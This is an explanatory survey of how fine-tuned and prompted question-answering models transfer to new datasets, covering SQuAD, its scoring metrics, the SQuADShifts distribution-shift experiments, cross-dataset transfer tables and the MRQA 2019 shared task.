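# How fine-tuned question-answering models and prompted language models transfer to new datasets

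## How question-answering models are trained, prompted and scored

Question answering is the natural language processing task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. In reading comprehension, one form of this task, the program has to answer from a passage of text it is given. Developers build reading-comprehension systems in two main ways. They can create a fine-tuned model by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on thousands of labelled examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. Or they can use a prompted model, which is a much larger general-purpose language model that receives the passage, the question and a request for an answer as input, while its weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training) stay unchanged.

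Users then run these systems on many kinds of text. *Two Kinds of Recall* (2023) reports over 650,000 downloads, in January 2023 alone, of one free model trained for the task on a single dataset of Wikipedia passages. Most of the people who downloaded it presumably wanted to ask about other text, such as contracts, clinical notes or customer emails. They need to know more than the model's score on its original dataset.

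*Question* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024), which compares the two kinds of system, gives a typical example. The passage is a short biography of the singer Beyoncé that ends with the sentence "She was raised in a Methodist household." The question is "Beyoncé was raised in what religion?" and the answer is "Methodist". This is extractive question answering, because the answer is a span, or run of words, in the passage. The format makes scoring easy because the right answer is a known string, but it excludes questions with answers such as "no" or a total that the passage doesn't state.

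### SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0

Most of the fine-tuned models in this literature learned the task from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They cut the articles into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each one and highlight the answers in the text. The workers wrote 107,785 questions, using a web page that disabled copy and paste and reminded them to use their own words. For the development and test portions, additional workers marked at least two more answers to each question, so a system's answer can match any of several references.

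The creators split the data by article, so no test question is about an article in the training set. But the test questions are still about Wikipedia articles, and the same kind of worker wrote them under the same instructions. Researchers call such test data in-distribution, and test data from a different source out-of-distribution.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that this lets a model pick whichever span looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. For SQuAD 2.0 they had crowdworkers add 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. For each one, the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and a worker asked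 for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph does not give it, but a model might wrongly answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". When the team checked 100 of the added questions by hand, 7% turned out to have an answer.

| Portion | SQuAD 1.1 questions | SQuAD 2.0 questions | Unanswerable in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 |
| Development | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 |
| Test | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 |

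About a third of the training questions in version 2.0 have no answer, compared with about half of the development and test questions. This difference affects how models learn to abstain.

### Exact match and F1

The two most common measures are exact match and F1. Both first convert the system's answer and the reference answer to lower case and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the fraction of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the fraction of the reference's words that occur in the system's answer. If a question has several references, the best match counts.

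If a system answers the Beyoncé question with "She was raised Methodist" and the reference is "Methodist", exact match is 0. Precision is 1/4 because one of the answer's four words occurs in the reference, and recall is 1 because the reference's only word occurs in the answer. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25, or 0.4, even though the answer is correct. "Methodist household" would get an F1 of 0.67, while "Methodism" would get 0 on both measures, the same as the wrong answer "Catholic".

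People lose marks this way too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers on the SQuAD test set against the other workers' answers, that worker got 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 (scores usually run from 0 to 100). Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Human scores also depend heavily on how they are measured. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human F1 at 90.5 on the development set, while *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a dataset of questions on news articles, reports 80.7 for people on SQuAD using a different method. So when a model scores lower on one dataset than on another, some of the drop may come from harder questions or less consistent references, which would lower people's scores too.

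For an unanswerable question, abstaining earns full marks on both measures and any other response scores zero. A program that abstained on every question would get an F1 of 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried in 2018 scored 66.3 on that test set, and human workers scored 89.5. The same system design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1.

### Fine-tuning an encoder to mark a span

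The standard training method comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT is an encoder, a neural network that turns each input token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the words on both sides of the token. The Google team pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens and training it to predict them.

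To fine-tune BERT on SQuAD, the team joins the question and the passage into one sequence, with a marker at the front and a separator between the two. The encoder outputs a vector Tᵢ for the token at each position i. The team then adds two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at position i is

P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

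where the sum runs over all positions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same formula with E in place of S gives the end. During training, the labelled example supplies the true start and end, and the procedure adjusts S, E and every weight in the encoder to raise the log-probability of those two positions. To answer a new question, the model scores each candidate span from i to j, with j no earlier than i, as S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ and returns the one with the highest score. In the Beyoncé passage the correct span starts and ends at "Methodist".

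In the larger version of BERT, S and E have 1,024 entries each, so they add only 2,048 numbers to a network of about 340 million. Training for three passes over SQuAD 1.1 took around half an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU (a specialised processor) and gave a model with an F1 of 91.0 on the development set.

A span predictor of this kind outputs only a pair of positions, so it cannot add stray words to its answer. It also always returns a span, even when the passage contains no answer. For SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues let the marker at the front of the input stand for "no answer". If C is the marker's vector, the no-answer score is S·C + E·C, and the model gives its best real span only if that span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold τ. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture, pretrained it for longer on ten times as much text, and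 added a separate classifier, trained together with the span predictor, that estimates whether the question has an answer. RoBERTa reached a test F1 of 89.8 on SQuAD 2.0, level with the human workers.

Users of such models often count a response as an abstention when the no-answer probability exceeds a threshold fitted to data. Fischer and colleagues found that the best threshold on SQuAD 2.0 was about 0.85 for a RoBERTa model and about 0.7 for the smaller DistilBERT. In the 2018 work on unanswerable questions, a threshold tuned on development data did slightly better than taking the most probable outcome. The team suspected this was because the training and test data had different shares of unanswerable questions. If so, the best threshold depends on how many questions lack answers. A model used with its SQuAD 2.0 threshold on a dataset where every question has an answer will still abstain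 on some questions, and all of those abstentions will be wrong.

### Prompting a language model

A prompted model does the same task by continuing a piece of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) defined three prompting settings while testing GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. A zero-shot input contains an instruction and no worked examples. A one-shot input contains one worked example, and a few-shot input contains as many as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The model's weights don't change in any of these settings. Few-shot prompting is also called in-context learning.

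For SQuAD 2.0, the input consists roughly of a title, the background passage, the question, and an open line for the answer, which the model fills in token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) puts an instruction above these, asking for the reply "Not in background" when the passage does not contain enough information. Its few-shot version adds four more passages with their questions.

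In the SQuAD 2.0 layout that Brown and colleagues print, even a "zero-shot" prompt can contain a solved question about the same passage. Their example gives a passage on the Blitz and a solved question about it (how many sorties the Luftwaffe flew in March 1941) before the question that the model has to answer. Fischer and colleagues left earlier questions out of their prompts because fine-tuned models get no such help. Their own prompt is still one-shot, since it includes the Beyoncé passage with its answer. It then lists the steps: decide whether the text answers the question, reply "unanswerable" if it does not, and otherwise give an exact quotation, as short as possible.

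A language model may not follow its instructions exactly. It may paraphrase, add a polite opening or explain why the question has no answer, as Fischer's team saw the Llama models do. These responses lower its score on metrics that compare strings.

In 2020, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 59.5 zero-shot, 65.4 one-shot and 69.8 few-shot on SQuAD 2.0, while the best fine-tuned system scored 93.0. Later models do much better. Brown and colleagues warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset may learn accidental regularities in it and then do badly elsewhere, and they listed "potential for robustness" among the advantages of zero-shot prompting. The robustness of prompted models was mostly conjecture at the time, because their tests compared scores within each dataset and did not follow a system from one dataset to another.

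### Instruction tuning

A plain language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks at once, each phrased as a request. Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each (such as "Please translate this sentence to French"), and trained a model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. To test reading comprehension, they trained a separate copy without any reading-comprehension data. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. When they trained on the same tasks without the instructions, performance on unseen tasks was substantially worse, so the phrasing accounts for a good part of the gain. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning lowered scores on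 unseen tasks.

Instruction tuning makes it harder to separate fine-tuned from prompted models, because the training data may include the dataset a researcher later uses as a test. *Instruction Finetuning for Leaderboard Generation from Empirical AI Research* (2024) reproduces templates for SQuAD 2.0 from the 2022 version of the FLAN collection. One of them reads "Try to answer this question if possible (otherwise reply "unanswerable")", with the passage above and the question below. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 through such templates counts as a prompted model on other datasets, but hardly on SQuAD 2.0 itself. If a developer does not publish its training data, outsiders cannot be sure whether a model was trained on the test dataset.

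### A higher score and a smaller drop

A claim that one kind of system "transfers better" can mean that it scores higher on the new data or that its score drops less in moving to it. In an invented example, system A has an F1 of 90 on SQuAD and 70 on a new dataset, while system B has 75 and 68. System A scores 2 points higher on the new dataset, but system B's score drops by 7 points, compared with 20 for system A.

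Which of these matters depends on the goal. A hospital that has a few hundred labelled questions about its own records can test both systems and should pick A. A buyer who has only the SQuAD scores needs to know how well they predict performance on other data, and A's 90 is a large overestimate while B's 75 is fairly accurate. A small drop is not good in itself, since a program that always returned the first word of the passage would score close to zero on every dataset and so would show almost no drop. For this reason some researchers look at effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-distribution score lies above what its in-distribution score predicts.

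In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that their best fine-tuned model and their best in-context model had similar average scores on 15 other datasets, although the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD. The result is a tie if the models are compared by their average scores on the other datasets, but a clear win for prompting if they are compared by how much they drop from their SQuAD scores.

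Calling a zero-shot model's lower score on a new dataset a "drop" can be misleading. If the model has never trained on SQuAD, then SQuAD is just another test set, and the difference between its scores on SQuAD and on other datasets mostly reflects how hard each dataset is and how well the model's phrasing matches the references.

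## SQuAD questions written for new sources of text

Question-answering datasets usually differ in several ways, including the source of the passages, the instructions to workers and the consistency of the reference answers. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tried to change only the passages. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. Later researchers call the four test sets SQuADShifts.

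### How the team built the test sets

For the Wikipedia set, the team drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD used, skipping any already in its training or development set. They used the text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, so that later edits would not make the new passages differ from the originals. The Times articles are from 2015. Newspaper paragraphs are shorter than Wikipedia's, so the team joined some of them to the paragraph that followed. The Reddit posts are from January 2016, and each passage contains a post's title and body, with links replaced by placeholders. The Amazon reviews come from the "Home and Kitchen" category. For all four sources, the team picked passages whose lengths in characters matched SQuAD's.

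Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the same web page and instructions as the original SQuAD workers, met the same entry requirements and earned the same hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. As before, one worker wrote and answered the questions on each paragraph, and others then answered the same questions. In one Times passage, a writer compares neighbouring families to sports teams. A worker asked which sport's team the writer's own family could fill, and the answer was baseball.

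The procedure differed from the original in two ways. SQuAD's creators had recruited workers through Daemo, a platform that had since closed, so the Berkeley team recruited directly on Mechanical Turk. Each worker also handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article, because workers preferred smaller jobs.

The models came from SQuAD's public leaderboard, which had taken submissions since 2016. They ranged from BiDAF, a popular 2016 design, to BERT and its 2019 successor XLNet, and the team ran each one with the exact settings its developers had submitted. The tests used SQuAD 1.1, so no model needed to abstain. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models and for people, and its last row gives the average drop across all the models.

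| | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test set | 9,533 | 7,938 | 10,065 | 9,803 | 9,885 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Average fall, all models | | 1.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

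### Adaptive overfitting and the new Wikipedia set

The Wikipedia set tests whether SQuAD leaderboard scores are inflated. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best on the test set. Some of those versions are better at the task, but others happen to suit those particular questions. After years of this, leaderboard scores could be well above what the same models would get on fresh questions from the same source, a problem called adaptive overfitting. It seemed likely for SQuAD after almost four years of intense competition.

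Miller and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test questions, S, and its error on the new ones, S′, into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L is the model's error, and D and D′ are the populations of questions that S and S′ come from. L_S − L_D is the effect of tuning to the old test set, which makes the error on S too low. L_D − L_D′ is the effect of changing the source. L_D′ − L_S′ is the sampling error from picking the new questions, which was about ±0.6 F1 points on the new Wikipedia set. If the new questions come from the same source by the same procedure, D and D′ are nearly the same, and a large remaining difference would point to tuning.

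Models scored only 1.5 points lower on average, and 95% of them came within 2.7 points of their old score. A straight line relating old scores to new ones explained 99% of the variation. The team found no flattening among the highest scores. Adaptive overfitting would cause flattening there, because tuning would account for more of the latest models' SQuAD scores.

Models with higher scores lost slightly more on the new Wikipedia set. Those in the low 70s lost almost nothing, while the best lost 2 to 3 points. Slightly noisier reference answers are a likelier cause than tuning to the leaderboard, because people also lost 2.7 points, the same as the top-ranked XLNet. When the team removed 85 faulty questions and the bad reference answers to 444 others, the models' scores on the new Wikipedia set rose by 0.86 points on average.

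A similar comparison of scores on SQuAD's development and test sets did reveal three outlying models. Their developers had trained them directly on the development set.

### The falls on the Times, Reddit and Amazon sets

Scores fell by only 3.8 points on the Times set, compared with 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Exact match fell more, by 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon.

These averages depend heavily on which models are included, because weak models lost much more than strong ones. On the Amazon set, BiDAF fell by 21.0 points and XLNet-123 by 9.2. In the straight-line fit, each extra point on SQuAD was associated with about 1.2 extra points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon. Progress on the leaderboard therefore carried over to new text. The model with the best SQuAD score would usually have been a good choice for product reviews too, but its score there would have been about 10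 points or more below its SQuAD score.

A few models broke the pattern. The top-ranked XLNet's F1 fell from 95.1 to 84.4 on the Times set, while XLNet-123, with almost the same SQuAD score, fell only to 92.8. The top-ranked model's exact match fell much further than its F1, by nearly 40 points, which suggests that it mostly found the right place in the passage but got the start or end of the answer wrong. The team standardised punctuation characters in case differences in them had caused the drop, but it persisted.

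UnsupervisedQA, which learned without labelled questions, had the smallest drop on Reddit, 4.9 points, but it scored only 54.7 on SQuAD.

The team also tested five models from a 2019 competition whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best, Delphi, scored 88.0 on Reddit and 87.7 on Amazon, higher than every model trained only on SQuAD. Several of the others gained little or no robustness, so training on extra datasets did not reliably help.

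### Whether the new questions are simply harder

Ambiguous questions or inconsistent reference answers would lower human scores too, so three of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the SQuAD development set. Each had first practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the references and learning, for instance, how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes.

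The researchers' F1 fell by 0.1 points on the Times set, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. They still scored 92.1 on Amazon, so its reference answers can't be so erratic that even a perfect reader would score only about 80. They had also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, so their scores on Reddit and Amazon were only about 0.3 points lower than on that set. The models scored about 12 points lower on Reddit than on the new Wikipedia set, and about 16 points lower on Amazon.

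People score above 90 on all five sets, which shows that a careful reader can answer the new questions and that the reference answers are good enough for correct answers to score well. The sets could still differ in difficulty, because an attentive researcher may be able to answer harder questions too.

For that reason the team also measured difficulty directly, using properties that SQuAD's creators had defined: the type of answer (a date, a person, a noun phrase), the difference in grammatical structure between the question and the sentence that answers it, and the kind of reasoning required. For each property, they calculated the score a model should get on the new mixture of questions if its score on each type stayed the same. For example, a model that scores 100 on noun-phrase answers and 75 on place names gets 87.5 on a test set split evenly between the two, and should get 82.5 on one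 with 30% noun phrases and 70% place names. If the new sets were harder because they contained more of the hard types, this calculation would predict the observed drops in score.

The predicted losses were much smaller than the actual ones. On Reddit, changes in answer type predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points and changes in grammatical structure a loss of 1.9, but the actual loss averaged 14.0. Changes in the kind of reasoning required predicted almost no loss, although the questions did differ in this respect. In hand-labelled samples of 192 questions per set, 20.3% of the Reddit questions and 18.8% of the Amazon questions needed outside knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 8.3% for SQuAD.

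The calculation assumes that a model does as well on a Reddit question of a given type as on a SQuAD question of the same type. Place-name questions about a rambling post could be harder than place-name questions about an encyclopedia article, and the calculation would not account for this. There is some evidence of this kind of difficulty, since models lost less on the questions where all the workers had given the same answer, which are presumably clearer. But cleaning up the Amazon set by hand lowered the average score by only 0.09 points, so faulty questions do not explain the drop.

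### What the design isolates

The task, instructions, web page, pay and passage lengths stayed the same while the source of the text changed. The new Wikipedia set also serves as a control for changes in the workers. The 2019 workers were different people from the 2016 workers, came through a different platform, and wrote about fewer paragraphs each. These changes affected the Wikipedia set too, where models lost only 1.5 points, so they can hardly account for a loss ten times as large on Reddit and Amazon.

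The control is imperfect because the questions change along with the text, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Different people wrote the questions for each source, and a worker reading a review of a frying pan will ask different things than one reading an article on a medieval treaty. Reddit text also has its own topics, slang and spelling, more first-person narration and looser structure, any of which could lower scores. The team said they could not explain why models did so well on the Times and so much worse on Reddit and Amazon. The experiment does not cover unanswerable questions, long documents or datasets whose question writers got different instructions, and in practice a new dataset often brings several of these at once.

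### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2020 scores are dated, and none came from a prompted model. Awadalla and colleagues later tested more than 350 models on the sets, including prompted ones. Researchers still use the sets in 2026. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how closely scores on new text follow scores on SQuAD, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on 2,048 SQuAD examples and tested on 256 questions from each set. With so few questions, the error margins are about six times as wide as on the full sets, which is fine for finding a trend across many training runs but too wide to rank two similar models.

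Nayak, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Instruction Tuning Datasets for Zero-Shot Task Adaptation*, tested versions of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on three of the four sets. Zhou, Li and Liang (2025), in *D-SCoRE*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 on all four, as released and after fine-tuning on about 75,000 human-written SQuAD questions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
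|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, zero-shot | | | 19.7 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned by the researchers, zero-shot | | | 73.8 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 52.2 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on SQuAD | 77.7 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 |

The models in the first two rows start from the same pretrained network, and much of the difference in their scores probably comes from the form of their answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct replies conversationally, and the extra words greatly reduce its precision. Nayak and colleagues trained the other model on a large mixture of existing language tasks, many of which call for short answers. The chat model's F1 of 13.0 on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that it misread the posts.

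The Qwen3 scores do not match those from 2020. The fine-tuned model got 77.7 on SQuAD, 15 points below BERT-Large, and lost almost 9 points on the new Wikipedia set, where the older models had lost 1.5. Zhou and colleagues used versions of the sets adapted for a question-generation benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. They also report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 tuned on machine-written questions got 78.0 on SQuAD and 39.5 on the new Wikipedia set. This looks wrong, since both sets consist of Wikipedia passages.

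Comparisons within the Qwen3 rows are safer. Without fine-tuning on SQuAD, the model scored 12.9 points lower on Reddit than on SQuAD, and 9.9 lower on Amazon. Fine-tuning raised the score on every set by 17 to 26 points, but widened the Reddit gap to 19.9 points. Unless SQuAD was in the model's original training data, the gap without fine-tuning cannot come from having learned patterns specific to SQuAD. This suggests that Reddit posts and product reviews are harder for language models in general, even though people find them about as easy as Wikipedia, and that some of the drop measured in 2020 had little to do with fine-tuning.

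## Training on one dataset and testing on others

The SQuADShifts sets change the source of the text and keep the rest of SQuAD's procedure. Most other datasets come from teams that chose their own question writers, passage lengths and rules for answers, so moving between them changes many things at once. In 2019 and 2020, several groups measured the total drop in performance by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on others. Nearly all of this work predates GPT-3, so the models are fine-tuned, mostly from BERT.

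In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019), a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD scored an F1 of 86.5 on SQuAD and between 35.6 and 77.5 on four other datasets. The researchers had removed the unanswerable questions, so abstention did not contribute to the drop.

### Five models on five datasets

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained a model on each of five datasets and tested it on the others. Each question in these datasets has either a span of text as its answer or no answer.

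| Dataset | Who asked the questions | Passages | Words per passage | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers reading the paragraph | Wikipedia paragraphs | 120 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | Wikipedia articles found afterwards | 746 | 2 |
| Natural Questions | People searching Google | Wikipedia paragraphs | 96 | 4 |
| QuAC | Crowdworkers questioning a partner | Wikipedia articles | 395 | 14 |
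| NewsQA | Crowdworkers shown a headline and summary | CNN articles | 709 | 4 |

The researchers converted all five datasets to SQuAD 2.0's format, fine-tuned a separate copy of the smaller BERT on each one with the same settings, and scored every model on every development set. The table of F1 scores has a row for each model and a column for each development set.

| Fine-tuned on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
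|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

The model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 scored 75.6 on SQuAD's own questions, 48.7 on Natural Questions, 46.7 on TriviaQA, 41.1 on NewsQA and 20.2 on QuAC. Of the five models tested on NewsQA, the one trained on NewsQA scored highest, at 60.1, followed by the SQuAD model at 41.1, the Natural Questions model at 24.7, the QuAC model at 13.8 and the TriviaQA model at 10.5.

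Scores are fairer to compare down a column than along a row, because every model in a column answers the same test questions. In every column, the model trained on that dataset came first, by 12 to 25 points. Along a row, the score can even rise on a new dataset, as when the QuAC model did better on SQuAD (39.4) than on QuAC (33.3). QuAC's questions are turns in a conversation, and Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns, so some questions are hard to interpret alone.

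Some of the asymmetries in the table only reflect how hard each test set is. The SQuAD model got 41.1 on NewsQA, and the NewsQA model got 52.1 on SQuAD. But dividing each score by that of the model trained on the target dataset gives 68% and 69%, so each dataset prepares a model for the other about equally well. By the same calculation, transfer between NewsQA and TriviaQA is uneven, with the NewsQA model reaching 65% on TriviaQA and the TriviaQA model reaching only 17% on NewsQA.

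The way TriviaQA was labeled may be part of the reason. Its creators collected quiz questions with known answers, then looked for documents. The training labels are the places where the answer string occurs, whether or not the surrounding text supports the answer. This method is called distant supervision. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that models fine-tuned on TriviaQA or SearchQA, a similar dataset of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, did relatively badly on most other datasets. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD had the best average. They noted that both quiz datasets have trivia questions, distant supervision and long passages, but did not test which of these was responsible.

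The SQuAD column is hard to interpret because a program that abstained on every SQuAD 2.0 development question would get an F1 of 50.1, and the four models trained on other datasets got between 39.4 and 53.5. Sen and Saffari took the higher scores as a sign that SQuAD is one of the easier test sets, but the scores may mostly reflect how often each model abstained.

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, avoided this problem by testing on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. Some skill transferred: their BERT model trained on 75,000 NewsQA examples got an exact match of 60.4 on SQuAD, compared with 78.0 for one trained on SQuAD. Across their datasets, the best model trained on a different dataset scored about 31.5% lower on average than a model trained on the target dataset. This average covers BERT and an older system, DocQA.

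Similar losses still appear in related tasks. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) trained BERT models to sort educational questions by the kind of thinking they require. The models' F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.28 on other datasets of the same type.

### Shortcuts that work on one dataset

A model may do badly on other datasets because it learned patterns that help only on its training data. Sen and Saffari looked for such patterns by corrupting the data in various ways.

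Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences in each test passage but left the questions unchanged. The SQuAD model's F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5, and the QuAC model's from 33.3 to 32.4. The TriviaQA and NewsQA models, whose datasets have the longest passages, lost more, falling from 58.7 to 38.7 and from 60.1 to 48.2. Sen and Saffari concluded that many questions do not require a model to understand how a paragraph fits together. That is a weakness in the test, but not necessarily in the model, since a person could also answer the Beyoncé question from its one relevant sentence.

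Sen and Saffari also removed parts of the questions. Given only the first word, the Natural Questions model scored 50.3, against 73.5 with the full question. A simple program with no reading-comprehension training scored 35.9 on the same dataset by returning the first person's name for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. The SQuAD model scored 22.8 with only the first word and 49.5 with no question. They attributed this rise mainly to unanswerable questions, and 49.5 is almost exactly the score for always abstaining.

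In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced the answers to some answerable training questions with random strings from the same passage, then tested on clean answerable questions. With half of the answers replaced, the SQuAD model's F1 fell only from 78.5 to 73.9, and with 90% replaced it was still 32.1. The TriviaQA model's F1 fell to zero at 90%. The researchers inferred that some SQuAD questions are trivially easy. Another explanation is that about 8,700 correct SQuAD examples remained even at 90%, and the random answers had no consistent pattern for the model to learn instead.

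The clearest shortcuts involved word overlap and negation. More models answered a question correctly when more of its words appeared in the passage. On unanswerable questions, high overlap made models more likely to answer when they should have abstained. A model that relies on overlap will do worse on a dataset whose questions share fewer words with their passages.

To test negation, the researchers inserted "n't" or "never" into every test question and measured how often the models still gave the original answer. The SQuAD model's F1 against the original answers dropped to 2.0, while the Natural Questions model's stayed at 68.9. The SQuAD model may have learned to abstain whenever it sees "n't" rather than to understand negation, because 85% of SQuAD training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, compared with 37% in Natural Questions. Abstaining would be a mistake on a dataset where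 negated questions have answers.

### The MRQA 2019 shared task

Training on several datasets might reduce the bad habits a model learns from one. A competition held from May to August 2019 tested this. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 datasets to one format and divided them into three groups of six. Teams could train on the first group, which contained SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They could test their models on the second group during development but not train on it. The organisers kept the third group secret until the end. Ten teams entered, and the organisers ranked them by average F1 on the 12 datasets in the last two groups.

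Converting the MRQA datasets to one format made some of them easier. Every answer had to be a span in the first 800 tokens of the passage, and the organisers dropped unanswerable questions. They kept only the questions from DROP, which requires counting and calculation, whose answers appear in the text. They turned multiple-choice exams into span questions by discarding the wrong options. MRQA scores therefore do not measure how well a model declines to answer unanswerable questions or computes answers.

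The table shows F1 scores for the organisers' stronger baseline, a BERT-Large model trained on a mixture of the six training sets, and for the winner, Baidu's D-NET. "Yes" in the fourth column means the questions were based on the passage.

| Test set | Group | Passages | Based on the passage | BERT-Large | D-NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | Development | Wikipedia | No | 84.7 | 89.0 |
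| QAST | Hidden | Lecture transcripts | Yes | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| MCTest | Hidden | Children's stories | Yes | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| QAMR | Hidden | Wikipedia | Yes | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| BioProcess | Hidden | Biology textbook | Yes | 63.6 | 75.6 |
| BioASQ | Development | Biomedical abstracts | No | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Hidden | Web snippets | No | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| TextbookQA | Development | School science textbooks | Yes | 53.2 | 67.6 |
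| TREC | Hidden | Wikipedia | No | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| DuoRC | Development | Film plots | No | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| DROP | Development | Wikipedia | Yes | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| RACE | Development | English exams | Yes | 41.4 | 53.5 |
| Average | | | | 61.8 | 72.5 |

Both systems scored higher on the hidden sets than on the development sets. D-NET averaged 76.1 on the hidden sets and 68.9 on the development ones. The teams knew nothing about the hidden sets, so those sets must have been easier.

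D-NET's main advantage was better pretraining. *D-NET* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned two newer encoders in place of BERT and combined their predictions. XLNet had been pretrained on much more web and news text, and Baidu's own ERNIE 2.0 had been pretrained on several extra tasks, such as putting sentences in order. Three other teams that used XLNet without ERNIE scored between 69.0 and 70.8, so most of D-NET's 10.7-point improvement over the baseline did not require combining different encoders.

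The Baidu team also trained BERT on other tasks alongside question answering. Having BERT continue to predict hidden words during fine-tuning raised its average on the development group from 66.4 to 67.5. Adding a task on whether one sentence implies another, or one on ranking paragraphs, gave no further gain. The submitted pair of models used none of these extra tasks.

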